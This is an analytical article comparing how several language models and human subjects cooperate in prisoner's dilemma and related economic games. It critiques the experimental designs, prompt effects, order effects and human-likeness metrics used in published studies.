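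They didn't rerun the prisoner's dilemma, and nobody appears to have repeated that half of the study exactly on a later model, though it would be easy because the script is public. The result can't be inferred from the drop in giving. A player in the dictator game doesn't have to guess what a partner will choose, so a version that gives less might still cooperate as often in the prisoner's dilemma if it predicts that the other player will cooperate too.

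In a later experiment by Gao and Raffo, which used quite different prompts, Alibaba's Qwen cooperated in every round with changing partners and Google's Gemma in 88%, compared with 28.5% for people. This makes it less likely that GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people in Brookins and DeBacker's study only because of the prompt. But Gao and Raffo's models played many rounds, so we can't tell from their rates whether GPT-3.5's 65% was typical of a one-shot game.

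## GPT-4 and GPT-4o when one player moves first

In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player chooses first and the other sees that choice before making their own. If Ken goes first in the 100-yen game, Aya still ends up 100 yen better off by keeping her money, whatever he chose.

In the simultaneous game, someone who would return a favour may still defect because she expects her partner to defect. A second mover already knows her partner's choice, so neither fear nor optimism about it can explain her own. If Aya gives after Ken has given, she passes up 100 yen that she could certainly have had. Unless she has misread the rules, she must care about something besides her own money, such as Ken's earnings, equality or returning a kindness.

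Ken still has to guess how Aya will respond, but he may have a selfish reason to give, which he never has in the simultaneous game. Let p be the chance that Aya gives if he gives, and q the chance that she gives if he keeps.

- By giving, he expects 200p yen.
- By keeping, he expects 300q + 100(1 − q) = 100 + 200q yen.

Giving earns more when p exceeds q by more than 0.5, for example when p is 0.8 and q is 0.2. A first mover who cooperates may therefore be generous or may be relying on the partner's generosity.

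### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against students in Zurich

Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play this game in *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation*. A later version of the paper, *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?* (Bauer, Liebich and Kosfeld, 2025), used a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. Both versions conclude that the models cooperate more than people do and overestimate how much people cooperate.

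The Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE, where the team ran the experiment, gives these second-mover cooperation rates for the 2023 edition:

| | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| People | 47% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 68.5% |

GPT-4 cooperated about twice as often as people when the first mover had cooperated, and more than four times as often when the first mover had defected. GPT-3.5 cooperated at nearly the same rate in both cases. All the models' percentages are multiples of 0.5, which would fit 200 replies per model. If so, the small difference between GPT-3.5's two rates could easily be chance.

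Brookins and DeBacker also found a cooperation rate of about 65% for GPT-3.5 in the simultaneous game. So the model cooperated roughly two-thirds of the time whether it knew the partner had cooperated, knew the partner had defected, or didn't know the partner's choice. The prompts differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but a model that favoured cooperation and responded little to its partner's choice would also produce these rates.

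The human rates match those in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma* (Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues, 2020), and Kosfeld worked on both studies, so the data are probably the same. In 2003, 96 students in Zurich played the game and earned an average of 27.70 Swiss francs, including 10 for turning up. Each student chose once as first mover and once for each situation a second mover could face. A die roll then determined which choices counted.

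As first movers, 56% of the students cooperated. Their second-mover choices fell into four patterns:

- 47% always defected.
- 38% copied the first mover.
- 9% always cooperated.
- 6% did the opposite of the first mover.

Of the 54 students who cooperated as first movers, 13 (about a quarter) always defected as second movers. Some of them probably cooperated first because they hoped to profit from a partner who would cooperate in return. A high rate of first-mover cooperation is therefore weak evidence of generosity, in people or in models, and second-mover cooperation rates are more informative.

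### A model of fairness and efficiency

Bauer and colleagues asked which preferences could explain the choices. Pure self-interest explained the behavior of 26% of the human subjects, but at most 2.5% of GPT-4's decisions and 0.5% of GPT-3.5's. Preferences that Miettinen and colleagues call "conditional welfare" explained 97% of GPT-4's decisions and 84% of GPT-3.5's.

In this model, which simplifies one by the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin, a player cares about both payoffs, but how much she cares about her partner's depends on who is ahead. In the usual form, she tries to maximise

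(1 − w) × own payoff + w × partner's payoff

where w can take one value when she earns more than her partner and another when she earns less. Suppose Ken has given. If Aya gives too, both have 200 yen, and the formula comes to 200 whatever w is. If she keeps, she has 300 and he has nothing, so it comes to 300(1 − w). She therefore gives if w is at least one third.

Now suppose Ken has kept. If Aya gives, she gets nothing and Ken gets 300, which the formula values at 300w. If she keeps, they each get 100. She again gives if w is at least one third, but w is now her weight for being behind, which is usually lower. If her weights are 0.4 when ahead and 0.1 when behind, she gives when Ken has given and keeps when he has kept.

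Aya's formula can produce unconditional cooperation, conditional cooperation or unconditional defection depending on its two weights, and this flexibility helps it fit. Miettinen and colleagues found that conditional welfare fitted about 82% of the students, while a model based on reciprocity and one based on Kantian morality each fitted about 83%. The Kantian model, in which a player asks what would happen if both sides followed her strategy, has only one adjustable number. Miettinen and colleagues warn that a high rate of fit is not enough, because a sufficiently permissive model fits anything.

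GPT-4's 97% is therefore consistent with a concern for welfare, but other motives might explain it just as well. In the 2023 abstract, Bauer and colleagues made the stronger claim that GPT "hyper-rationally aims to maximize social welfare" while also striving for self-preservation. In Bauer's summary, *GPT cooperates more than humans, finds research*, self-preservation means that the model gives its own payoff more weight than the human's. The 2025 abstract drops both phrases and concludes that GPT is a poor substitute for people's individual decisions but may reflect the preferences behind them.

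### GPT-4o in six games

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of human data for comparison. This team is different from the Lu and colleagues who reviewed Brookins and DeBacker's work. The human data came from *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (Van Leeuwen and Alger, 2023), in which students and other subjects at Tilburg University played 18 games, six of them sequential prisoner's dilemmas. The subjects first had to pass a quiz on the instructions. They earned an average of 18.80 euros, at 17 cents a point.

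The human cooperation rates come from all 136 subjects, not the 112 that Lu and colleagues report. The 112 are those whose preferences Van Leeuwen and Alger could estimate reliably.

Lu and colleagues ran 50 simulated sessions with the 6 August 2024 release of GPT-4o at a temperature of 1, starting a new conversation for each game. In a single short reply, the model had to give its choice as first mover, its choices as second mover if the first mover cooperated or defected, and three forecasts of what others would do. Lu and colleagues excluded the 3.2% of replies that broke this format.

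The table orders the six games by the cooperation index K.

| T, R, P, S | K | People, first move | GPT-4o, first move | People, after cooperation | GPT-4o, after cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 45, 15, 10 | 0.38 | 18% | 94% | 15% | 90% |
| 90, 55, 20, 10 | 0.44 | 24% | 98% | 20% | 100% |
| 90, 65, 25, 10 | 0.50 | 29% | 94% | 31% | 98% |
| 90, 75, 30, 10 | 0.56 | 30% | 98% | 40% | 100% |
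| 80, 65, 25, 20 | 0.67 | 35% | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 80, 75, 30, 20 | 0.75 | 43% | 98% | 50% | 98% |
| All six | | 30% | 97% | 31% | 98% |

People who moved first cooperated more often at each higher value of K. When the first player had cooperated, how often people cooperated in return depended heavily on T − R, the number of points they gave up by doing so. They cooperated 50% of the time when they gave up 5 points and 15% of the time when they gave up 45. GPT-4o cooperated at least 90% of the time in every game, so its rate could vary little with the payoffs.

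In simultaneous games, a model might cooperate only because it expects its partner to. The second-mover results rule this out for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Both cooperated more than 90% of the time when their partner had already cooperated and defecting would certainly have earned them more. GPT-4o did so even though its prompt told it to base decisions on what would maximise its points. Van Leeuwen and Alger gave their human subjects no such advice.

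Misunderstanding remains a possible explanation. In another test, Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o to be purely self-interested and earn as many points as possible. It still cooperated every time the first player had cooperated, giving up 5 to 45 points each time. When the first player had defected, it cooperated 34% of the time, compared with 2% under the ordinary prompt. A player who understood both the game and the instruction would have defected in both situations.

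### Does GPT-4o cooperate after a defection?

The main text and a footnote in Lu and colleagues' paper seem to conflict because they describe GPT-4o's behavior under different instructions. For the main results, the researchers shortened the instructions written for humans, and GPT-4o's cooperation fell close to zero after the first mover defected. They also ran the original instructions as a check, and the footnote reports that the model still cooperated after a defection.

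| | First move | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, rewritten instructions | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, original instructions | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The results are robust to the change in instructions only for the first two decisions, although Lu and colleagues describe them as robust. For the third, changing the instructions moved the rate by 93 percentage points, from below the human rate to far above it. The original instructions are closer to what the people read, so they allow a fairer comparison. The two versions differ in too many ways to identify the cause. For example, the rewritten one adds the advice to maximise points and leaves out the explanation that people in a laboratory will meet in random pairs.

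The answer format may also have influenced the models' choices. The prompt always listed the cooperative option first and coded it as 1, with 0 for defection. A model biased towards the digit 1 would answer 1, 1, 1, which is what GPT-4o nearly always did under the original instructions. The prompt also included two sample answers. The first contained the choices 1, 1, 0, which GPT-4o usually gave under the rewritten instructions.

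Neither bias can fully explain the results. In an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it, GPT-4o accepted a split that gave it 15 points and the proposer 85 only 54% of the time, although accepting was also coded as 1. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini received the same prompt and cooperated in at most 2% of replies in each of the three decisions. Still, Lu and colleagues could have measured the effect of the format by swapping the codes at random and removing the samples.

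GPT-4's 68.5% in Bauer and colleagues' experiment was measured with different instructions and perhaps different payoffs. GPT-4o's rate changed so much when only the instructions changed that we can't conclude from the gap between the two models' rates after defection that GPT-4o is less forgiving.

### What fine-tuning changed

Lu and colleagues mainly aimed to change GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples). They wrote two sets of 400 sequential dilemmas with worked solutions. They used one set to train the model to maximise its own expected points, and the other to train it to give equal weight to its own points and to what it would earn if both players followed its strategy.

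| Fine-tuned version | First move | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moral | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The selfish version stopped cooperating as second mover, which the prompt asking for self-interest had failed to achieve. But it cooperated every time as first mover, although its own forecasts implied that defecting would bring a higher payoff. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training examples contained too many games in which cooperating first was the selfish choice. In a test that recorded only first moves, this version would have appeared slightly more cooperative than ordinary GPT-4o, even though it never reciprocated cooperation as second mover.

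### Too optimistic about people

Bauer and colleagues asked the models how likely a human was to cooperate after the model cooperated or defected, and judged the answers far too optimistic. On average, the Zurich students had expected a 49% cooperation rate after cooperation and 20% after defection, close to the actual rates of 47% and 16%.

GPT-4o's forecasts in the six Tilburg games were also much too high:

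| | What people did | What people expected | What GPT-4o expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 30% | 33% | 53% |
| After cooperation | 31% | 28% | 67% |
| After defection | 6% | 11% | 33% |

Part of this apparent optimism may be caution. A forecaster who knows little will tend to guess near 50%, which would look optimistic here because the true rates were all well below that. The prompt also did not specify who the other participants were. If GPT-4o had treated them as copies of itself, 67% would have been too low, because it cooperated 98% of the time in that position.

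Miettinen and colleagues found that their students tended to expect others to act as they themselves did. GPT-4o may do something similar. Under the original instructions, it nearly always cooperated after a defection and predicted that 57% of others would do the same, up from 33%. It also wrote its forecasts after its choices, so the choices could have influenced the forecasts directly.

Optimism could account for some of GPT-4o's cooperation as first mover, but not all of it. Take the game with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, for which it forecast 63% cooperation after cooperation and 32% after defection. A selfish first mover who believed this would expect

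- 0.63 × 45 + 0.37 × 10 = 32 points from cooperating
- 0.32 × 90 + 0.68 × 15 = 39 points from defecting

and would defect. GPT-4o cooperated 94% of the time. Repeating the calculation for the other games shows that its average forecasts would justify selfish cooperation in only three of the six.

### Is it maximising social welfare?

The same game directly tests whether models maximise social welfare, if welfare means the two players' total earnings. When the first mover has cooperated, the second mover can cooperate too, which gives each player 45 points, or defect, which gives her 90 and her partner 10. Defecting raises the total from 90 to 100, so someone who wanted the largest total would defect. After a defection, the same person would cooperate, because this raises the total from 30 to 100. Van Leeuwen and Alger calculate that a strongly altruistic second mover would choose the same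 way.

GPT-4o did the opposite. Under the rewritten instructions, it cooperated 90% of the time after the first player cooperated and 2% of the time after the first player defected. Cooperating after a defection would also have raised the total in the other five games, by at least 40 points in each, but GPT-4o hardly ever did so.

Its behaviour under the original instructions comes closer, because there it did cooperate after the other player defected. But in the game with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, it also cooperated every time the other player had cooperated. This gave it 45 fewer points than defecting would have and lowered the two players' total by 10.

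Adding a preference for its own payoff, as Bauer and colleagues do for the models they tested, makes the fit worse. For GPT-4o to return the favour in this game, the conditional welfare formula requires

45 ≥ 90(1 − w) + 10w

so w must be at least 0.56. GPT-4o would have to care more about its partner's points than about its own whenever it was ahead.

Under the rewritten instructions, a simpler description is that GPT-4o, as second mover, chooses the outcome in which both players earn the same, which is R each after cooperation and P each after defection. This agrees with estimates by Lu and colleagues, who fitted a formula that includes a penalty for earning more than the partner. The penalty's weight was 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. However, copying the partner's move would produce the same choices, so these games can't distinguish the two rules. Neither rule fits GPT-4o's choices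 under the original instructions, where it answered most defections with cooperation and so earned far less than its partner.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may differ from GPT-4o in this respect. Bauer and colleagues could test their original claim the same way by giving the two earlier models a game in which one player's defection raises the players' total payoff.

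## Chatbots from five companies against players on a teaching platform

GPT-4o was compared with only 136 people. In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) used a far larger pool of players, drawn from nine years of records from MobLab, a website where teachers run economic games in class. They compared these players' choices with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in six games, including a prisoner's dilemma. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, and a follow-up later that year added models from Meta, Google, Anthropic and Mistral.

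### Push or pull

On MobLab, the dilemma is a choice between two cards. A student can push $400 to her partner or pull $300 to herself. Burke, in *Tips for Game Theory Classes*, recommends the game for introducing dominant strategies without a payoff matrix. Pushing is cooperation, and a student earns:

| | Partner pushes | Partner pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Student pushes | R = $400 | S = $0 |
| Student pulls | T = $700 | P = $300 |

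This is Aya and Ken's game with a smaller multiplier, since each player can give up $300 to give the partner $400. A player who pulls gets $300 more than one who pushes, whatever the partner does. If both push, each earns only $100 more than if both pull, so K is 0.14, lower than in any of the four games that Charness and colleagues used.

Mei and colleagues tested the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 dated 1 March and 14 March 2023, at a temperature of 1. They gave the chatbots the students' instructions and OpenAI's default system prompt, which describes the model as a helpful assistant. They did not tell the chatbots to pretend to be human, as Brookins and DeBacker had told GPT-3.5. A high cooperation rate therefore can't come from a wrong guess about how people play, though the helpful role could encourage cooperation.

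| | Pushed in the first round |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.7% |
| People | 45.1% |

It isn't clear how many answers these percentages are based on. Mei and colleagues mention 30 sessions per game in one place and 90 valid answers for this game in another, but no whole number of answers out of 30 or 90 gives GPT-4's 91.67%. Sixty answers per chatbot would fit both percentages, with 55 cooperative answers from GPT-4 and 46 from GPT-3.5. In their description of a full five-round run, the first-round counts are 29 out of 30 for GPT-4 (97%) and 21 out of 30 for GPT-3.5 (70%). On either set of figures, both chatbots cooperated at well above the human rate.

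GPT-3.5's cooperation rate is 11 points higher than the 65% that Brookins and DeBacker found, possibly with the same version of the model. The difference could be due to the wording, the role and the number of rounds, which all differed between the studies, or to chance, since there were only about 60 answers.

Mei and colleagues also calculated average first-round earnings against a randomly chosen student. GPT-4 would earn $205 and its partner $531, while a student would earn $345. They regard the chatbots' departures from human behaviour as positive and suggest that such systems may suit negotiation and dispute resolution. That may be true of a mediator, but someone who sent GPT-4 to negotiate on her own behalf would earn $140 less per round, on average, than if she had sent a typical student.

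### The first of five rounds

Each pair played five rounds, so even the first-round rates don't come from a one-shot game. A selfish player may push at the start to keep her partner pushing. Suppose Aya thinks her partner either plays tit for tat or always pulls. She could always pull, or she could push first, then copy her partner's previous move until the last round, when she pulls.

- Against tit for tat, the second plan earns 4 × 400 + 700 = $2,300, and always pulling earns 700 + 4 × 300 = $1,900.
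- Against a partner who always pulls, the second plan earns 0 + 4 × 300 = $1,200, and always pulling earns 5 × 300 = $1,500.

Pushing first therefore gains $400 or loses $300, and is worth it if the chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player is above 3/7, or 43%. Among the students, 45% pushed in the first round. A student who guessed this rate, and assumed that everyone who pushed was playing tit-for-tat, could have pushed purely to make more money.

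The human rate of 45% looks high for these payoffs. Charness and colleagues found 23% cooperation in a one-shot game with a slightly higher K of 0.17, and Mengel's regression predicts 19% for the MobLab payoffs. The MobLab rate is 22 to 26 points higher than these, and Dal Bó found a similar difference between one-shot games and the first round of four-round games. The MobLab students differed from Dal Bó's in many other ways, but 45% is probably too high a baseline for one-shot play.

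The chatbots, like people, may push more when they expect further rounds, so we can't replace the 45% with 20% and conclude that their lead is really 55 or 70 points. GPT-4 did respond to its partner's moves. When the partner pulled in the first round, GPT-4 switched to pulling in every session it had begun with a push. By the third round it was pushing again in 25 of 30 sessions, although the partner had pulled twice. Its cooperation was more conditional than that of GPT-4o, which cooperated after 95% of defections under the original Tilburg instructions.

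### Who the students were

MobLab's records cover 88,595 people in 15,236 sessions across all games from 2015 to 2023. Most were college or high-school students, and Mei and colleagues name this reliance on students as a limitation. The players came from 59 countries, but about six in ten sessions took place in the United States, with far fewer in Canada and Poland, the next most common locations.

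Sampling error hardly matters with so many people. Even if only a tenth of them had played the prisoner's dilemma, the 45% would be accurate to within about one percentage point. It is less certain what that average represents, because teachers ran the sessions. Burke explains that teachers use the games to teach a lesson and can change the number of rounds.

Some students may have analyzed the game in class before they played it. In a teaching note for another version of the dilemma, with payoffs of $14, $10, $6 and $2, MobLab advises teachers to ask which choice earns more if the partner cooperates and which earns more if the partner defects, and to let students find the dominant strategy themselves. Students who had just done this exercise would probably defect more than the students in Nottingham, who only had to show that they could read the payoffs. But playing with classmates could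 make people more cooperative than playing with strangers. We can't tell from the pooled rate how large either effect is.

Most students on the platform play for no money, although some teachers tie grades to results. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, because the chatbots weren't playing for anything either. But students lose no money by being generous with imaginary dollars, so their rate may overstate how often they would give up real money.

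### A Turing test without a conversation

In Alan Turing's original test, an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mei and colleagues replaced the interrogator with a calculation:

1. Draw one choice at random from the chatbot's answers.
2. Draw one choice at random from the people's.
3. Check how common each choice is among people. The more common one counts as more human, and two identical choices are a tie.
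4. Repeat this 10,000 times and compare the chatbot's wins with its losses.

Averaged over all the games, GPT-4 won 45.2% of the draws and lost 31.3%, whereas a random person put through the same procedure would win as often as she lost. By this measure, GPT-4 seemed more typically human than people do. Stanford University's *Study finds ChatGPT’s latest bot behaves like humans, only better* presents the study as one of the first in which an AI passed a rigorous Turing test.

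GPT-4 did badly in the prisoner's dilemma, however. A player who pulls beats one who pushes, and 54.9% of people pulled. GPT-4 could win only when it pulled and the person pushed, which has a probability of 0.083 × 0.451, or 3.8%. It lost when it pushed and the person pulled, which has a probability of 0.917 × 0.549, or 50.3%. GPT-3.5, which cooperated less, won 10.5% of the time and lost 42.1%.

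From this one might conclude that the test penalises models for cooperating too much. It does so only because slightly more than half of the students defected. Suppose instead that 55% of people push, roughly the average rate among the Mechanical Turk workers whom Gächter and colleagues studied. Now a push beats a pull, and three imaginary models would score as follows:

| How often the model pushes | Wins | Ties | Losses |
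|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 45% | 55% | 0% |
| 55% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 45% | 20% | 50% | 30% |

The model that always cooperates never loses, although its cooperation rate is 45 percentage points above the human rate. The model that matches the human rate exactly breaks even. The third model's rate differs from the human rate by 10 points, and it loses more often than it wins.

The pattern holds for any pair of rates. Let h be the share of people who push and m the share of the model's answers that are pushes. If most people pull, the model's wins minus its losses are

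(1 − m)h − m(1 − h) = h − m

If most people push, the result is m − h. Either way, a model improves its score by making the majority's choice more often, even after it has passed the human rate. In the MobLab data, a model that always pulled would win 45% of the draws and lose none. The test therefore measures how typical each individual choice is. Comparing the two cooperation rates directly would show whether a model cooperates as often as people do.

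### Five newer models

In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the games with models available at the end of July 2024. The team included all four researchers from the first study. They collected 50 valid answers per model and used the same human data. The wins and losses below are for the prisoner's dilemma only.

| | Cooperation rate | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
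| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 100% | 0% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 100% | 0% | 55% |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | 100% | 0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 94% | 3% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 60% | 18% | 33% |
| People | 45% | 25% | 25% |

All five models cooperated more often than the students, so high cooperation rates like those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 weren't limited to OpenAI's models. GPT-4o's rate is close to the 97% that Lu and colleagues found for a later release when it moved first.

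Fifty answers per model are too few to rank the top four. A model that pushes 94% of the time would still push in all 50 answers about once in 22 attempts, so Claude, Llama and Mistral may be no more cooperative than GPT-4o. Gemini's lead over people is also uncertain. It pushed 30 times out of 50, which gives a 95% interval of 46% to 74%, and one fewer push would have brought the human rate inside the interval.

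A cooperation rate of 100% doesn't show whether a model responded to the payoffs. Xie and colleagues used one payoff matrix and one pair of card names, so a model that favored the word "push" would have produced the same result. This would have been easy to check by varying the amounts. If pushing sent the partner only $200, two players who pushed would earn less than two who pulled, and it would be hard to call a model cooperative if it still pushed every time.

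Models from the same company also played differently. Xie and colleagues tested 17 model versions and report that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) played more conservatively than the 70-billion version in several games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

The Turing test doesn't measure whether a model reproduces the variety in a population, so the study also used the Wasserstein distance. This is the minimum total of probability moved, multiplied by the distance it moves, needed to turn one distribution into the other. With only two choices, it equals the difference between the model's cooperation rate and the human players' rate, which is 15 percentage points for Gemini, 49 for GPT-4o and 55 for the other three models.

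Over all the games, the two measures rank the models differently. Llama 3.1 drew most often in the Turing test, 46.4% of the time on average, but three of the other four flagship models had a distribution of choices closer to people's. Gemini, whose choices were closest to people's in the prisoner's dilemma, had the worst average in the Turing test, with 30% wins and 53% losses. An overall score for human likeness is therefore a poor guide to how a model will play the prisoner's dilemma.

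### How much weight on the partner's money?

Mei and colleagues also asked what the chatbots seemed to be maximising. They assumed that a player maximises a weighted sum of the two payoffs, with weight b on her own and 1 − b on her partner's. Unlike in the conditional welfare formula, these weights don't depend on who is ahead. The value of b that best predicted the choices over all the games was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people. A player with a b of 0.5 maximises the sum of the two payoffs. Xie and colleagues obtained 0.5 for the newer models too.

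The prisoner's dilemma is weaker evidence for this conclusion than the high cooperation rates suggest. A push costs the player $300 and brings the partner $400, so she pushes if 400(1 − b) is more than 300b, meaning that b, the weight on her own payoff, is below 4/7 (about 0.57). A player who weighs both payoffs equally will therefore always push, and so will one who cares only about her partner. Pushing also doesn't show whether a player wants a larger total or wants to be nice, because every push adds $100 to the total. In the Tilburg games, where a larger total sometimes required defecting, GPT-4o usually cooperated and accepted the smaller total.

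Mei and colleagues then estimated b separately for each game with a logistic model, which allows for some randomness in the choices. For the prisoner's dilemma, their estimates were 0.572 for people and 0.568 for GPT-4. Xie and colleagues estimated 0.566 for the three models that always pushed. By these estimates, the chatbots are hardly less selfish than the students, though GPT-4 pushed twice as often.

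The near-agreement comes from the formula. For these payoffs it gives

probability of pushing = 1 / (1 + e^(700b − 400))

The exponent is zero at b = 4/7, where the player pushes half the time. Because the formula multiplies b by 700, a tiny change in b changes the prediction greatly. The player almost always pushes at b = 0.55 and almost never at b = 0.60. Any player who mixes pushing and pulling will therefore have an estimated b very close to 0.57. The cooperation rates are much more informative than the weights, so anyone quoting the weights should also give the rates.

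### From testing chatbots to steering them

The team's 2025 successor paper looks instead for clues about why people choose as they do. MobLab's *Using large language models to categorize strategic situations and decipher motivations* summarises the method, which is to vary the system prompt until the model's answers cover the full range of human choices. The researchers then examine the wording of the successful prompts. *AI Behavioral Science*, a set of slides by Mei, Xie and colleagues, gives an example from the dictator game. A prompt describing the model as naturally generous produces gifts of 70%, while one describing it as assertive and focused on its own benefit produces gifts of 30%. The MobLab games listed in the slides don't include the prisoner's dilemma.

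A researcher could easily close the gap in cooperation rates by giving 45% of the simulated students a prompt that makes the model always push and the other 55% a prompt that makes it always pull. The simulated class would match the MobLab rate exactly, but only because she chose the mixture to match it. To find out whether the simulation predicts anything about people, she would have to keep the same mixture of prompts, raise the amount pushed from $400 to $600, and see whether cooperation rose as much as it does in a real class.

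## Four models in a Japanese experiment with three stake sizes

All five of the newer chatbots that Xie and colleagues tested cooperated more often than the students on MobLab, but Polachek and colleagues found two models that hardly cooperated. They repeated the Japanese experiment that Aya and Ken's 100-yen game comes from, using ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4.0, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese company. The students in the Japanese experiment had given their money away in 45% of games, compared with about 8% for ChatGPT-4.0 and about 6% for DeepSeek-R1.

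### Why the students gave more when it cost less

In their Study 2, Yamagishi and colleagues brought 162 students into a laboratory at Hokkaido University. Each student sat in an isolated booth and played 30 keep-or-give games, each with a new partner, without learning what any partner had chosen. The stake was 100, 200 or 400 yen, with ten games at each stake in random order. Raising the stake multiplies all four payoffs by the same number, so the cooperation index K is 0.33 in every game.

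The students gave much less often when the stake was higher. Yamagishi and colleagues show the rates for each stake only in a chart, but a test statistic in the later article gives the size of the drop. Polachek and colleagues report z = 22.76 for the difference between 100 and 400 yen. With 1,620 choices at each stake and an average rate near 45%:

- standard error ≈ √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 1,620) = 0.0175
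- difference ≈ 22.76 × 0.0175 = 0.40, or 40 percentage points

Polachek and colleagues also report that the students' rate at 100 yen was close to the averages of GPT-3.5 and Gemini, both about 60%. The students' rate at 400 yen must then have been around 20%.

Most earlier studies had found that stakes matter little, but nearly all of them showed each person a single stake. Yamagishi and colleagues suggest that people who see several stakes become "moral bargain hunters", who like to think of themselves as good and give when they can get that feeling for the least money. Two other experiments support this. In Study 1, 479 residents of suburban Tokyo gave less often as the stake rose from 300 to 1,500 yen, even when they moved second and knew that their partner had given. Fear of a selfish partner therefore can't fully explain the drop. In Study 3, 434 of the same residents played a single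 game in which they could give any part of 1,000 yen in steps of 100, and they gave 32% on average. Of the 151 who gave nothing in that game, 72% had given away 300 yen in Study 1, but only 25% had given away 1,500.

### Three games in one query

Polachek and colleagues told each model, which was playing a student, that it did not know the other participant and would not meet them. It had to answer A to send the money or B to keep it. Two more games followed in the same query, each with "a different study participant" and a different stake. The models never learned what a partner had chosen. The students had played thirty games, but that many would have exceeded the amount of text a model could handle in one interaction.

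They divided the 400 queries per model among four orders of the stakes. These are the shares of valid answers that sent the money:

| | 100 yen | 200 yen | 400 yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.7% | 59.6% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 56.9% | 60.4% | 64.7% |
| ChatGPT-4.0 | 8.4% | 8.8% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% |

No model reproduced the students' pattern. GPT-3.5 and Gemini were near the human rate at 100 yen and appeared to become slightly more generous as giving cost more. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 kept the money at every stake. Polachek and colleagues describe these two models' play as close to the Nash equilibrium with occasional errors, and point out that it contradicts the MobLab study's portrayal of models as generous.

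Unusable replies don't explain how rarely GPT-4 sent the money. It failed to give a valid letter most often at 100 yen, in 33 of 400 games. Even if all 33 had been attempts to send the money, its rate at that stake would have been only 16%.

### An order effect that looks like a stake effect

GPT-3.5's cooperation rate depended on whether a game came first, second or third, and hardly at all on the size of the stake. In each of the four orders, the rate fell from 75–85% in the first game to 20–30% in the third. Gemini and GPT-4 also cooperated most in the first game and least in the third.

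The four orders were 100–200–400, 400–200–100, 200–400–100 and 100–400–200. The 100-yen game came first twice and last twice, but never second. This is enough to produce a false stake effect. Take the midpoints of GPT-3.5's two ranges, 80% for the first game and 25% for the third. Its average over all games was 58.7%, so the rate in the second game must have been about

3 × 58.7 − 80 − 25 = 71%

Most of the fall therefore came between the second game and the third. Now suppose that the stake has no effect whatever and that each order has the same number of queries. The average for each stake then depends only on the positions in which it appeared:

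| Stake | Its position in the four orders | Rate predicted from position alone | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 yen | 1, 3, 3, 1 | 52.5% | 52.7% |
| 200 yen | 2, 2, 1, 3 | 61.8% | 59.6% |
| 400 yen | 3, 1, 2, 2 | 61.8% | 63.7% |

The prediction for 100 yen is almost exact, and the remaining difference between 200 and 400 yen is small enough to be chance. So GPT-3.5 probably didn't become more generous at higher stakes. Instead, the 100-yen game came last more than a third of the time. The orders 100–200–400, 200–400–100 and 400–100–200 would have prevented this, because each stake would appear once in each position. GPT-3.5 would then average about 59% at all three stakes.

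GPT-3.5's average cooperation rate of 59% is also misleading. It is close to the rate for students playing for 100 yen, but the model didn't cooperate at that rate in the first game or the third. Polachek and colleagues warn that researchers who ignore the order of the games could believe that such a model imitates people.

If the experiment had used only the rising order, GPT-3.5 would have given about 80% of the time at 100 yen, 71% at 200 and 25% at 400, and a researcher could have wrongly concluded that it reproduced the human stake effect. With only the falling order, the model would have shown a strong effect in the opposite direction. Yamagishi and colleagues' research on people had a similar weakness in Study 1, which always presented the stakes from lowest to highest. They randomised the order in Study 2 partly for this reason.

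The third game is also the best place to look for moral bargain hunting, because all three prices have appeared by then. In the falling order, a good deed costs 100 yen in the last game, less than in the two before it. The students gave about 60% of the time at that price, while GPT-3.5 gave only 20–30% of the time, as it did when the last game was for 400 yen.

DeepSeek-R1's cooperation rates, by contrast, didn't differ significantly between the rising and falling orders. It cooperated slightly more when the stakes changed irregularly (7.6%) than when they rose or fell steadily (4.0%). This difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is too small to matter much here.

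We can only guess why the other models gave less as a query went on. Repetition can't be the cause, because a model that tends to repeat itself would have stayed at A. The models may have been imitating a student who varies her answers, or treating two gifts as generous enough. Gächter and colleagues found that people's cooperation also declined over eight games without feedback, but much less steeply.

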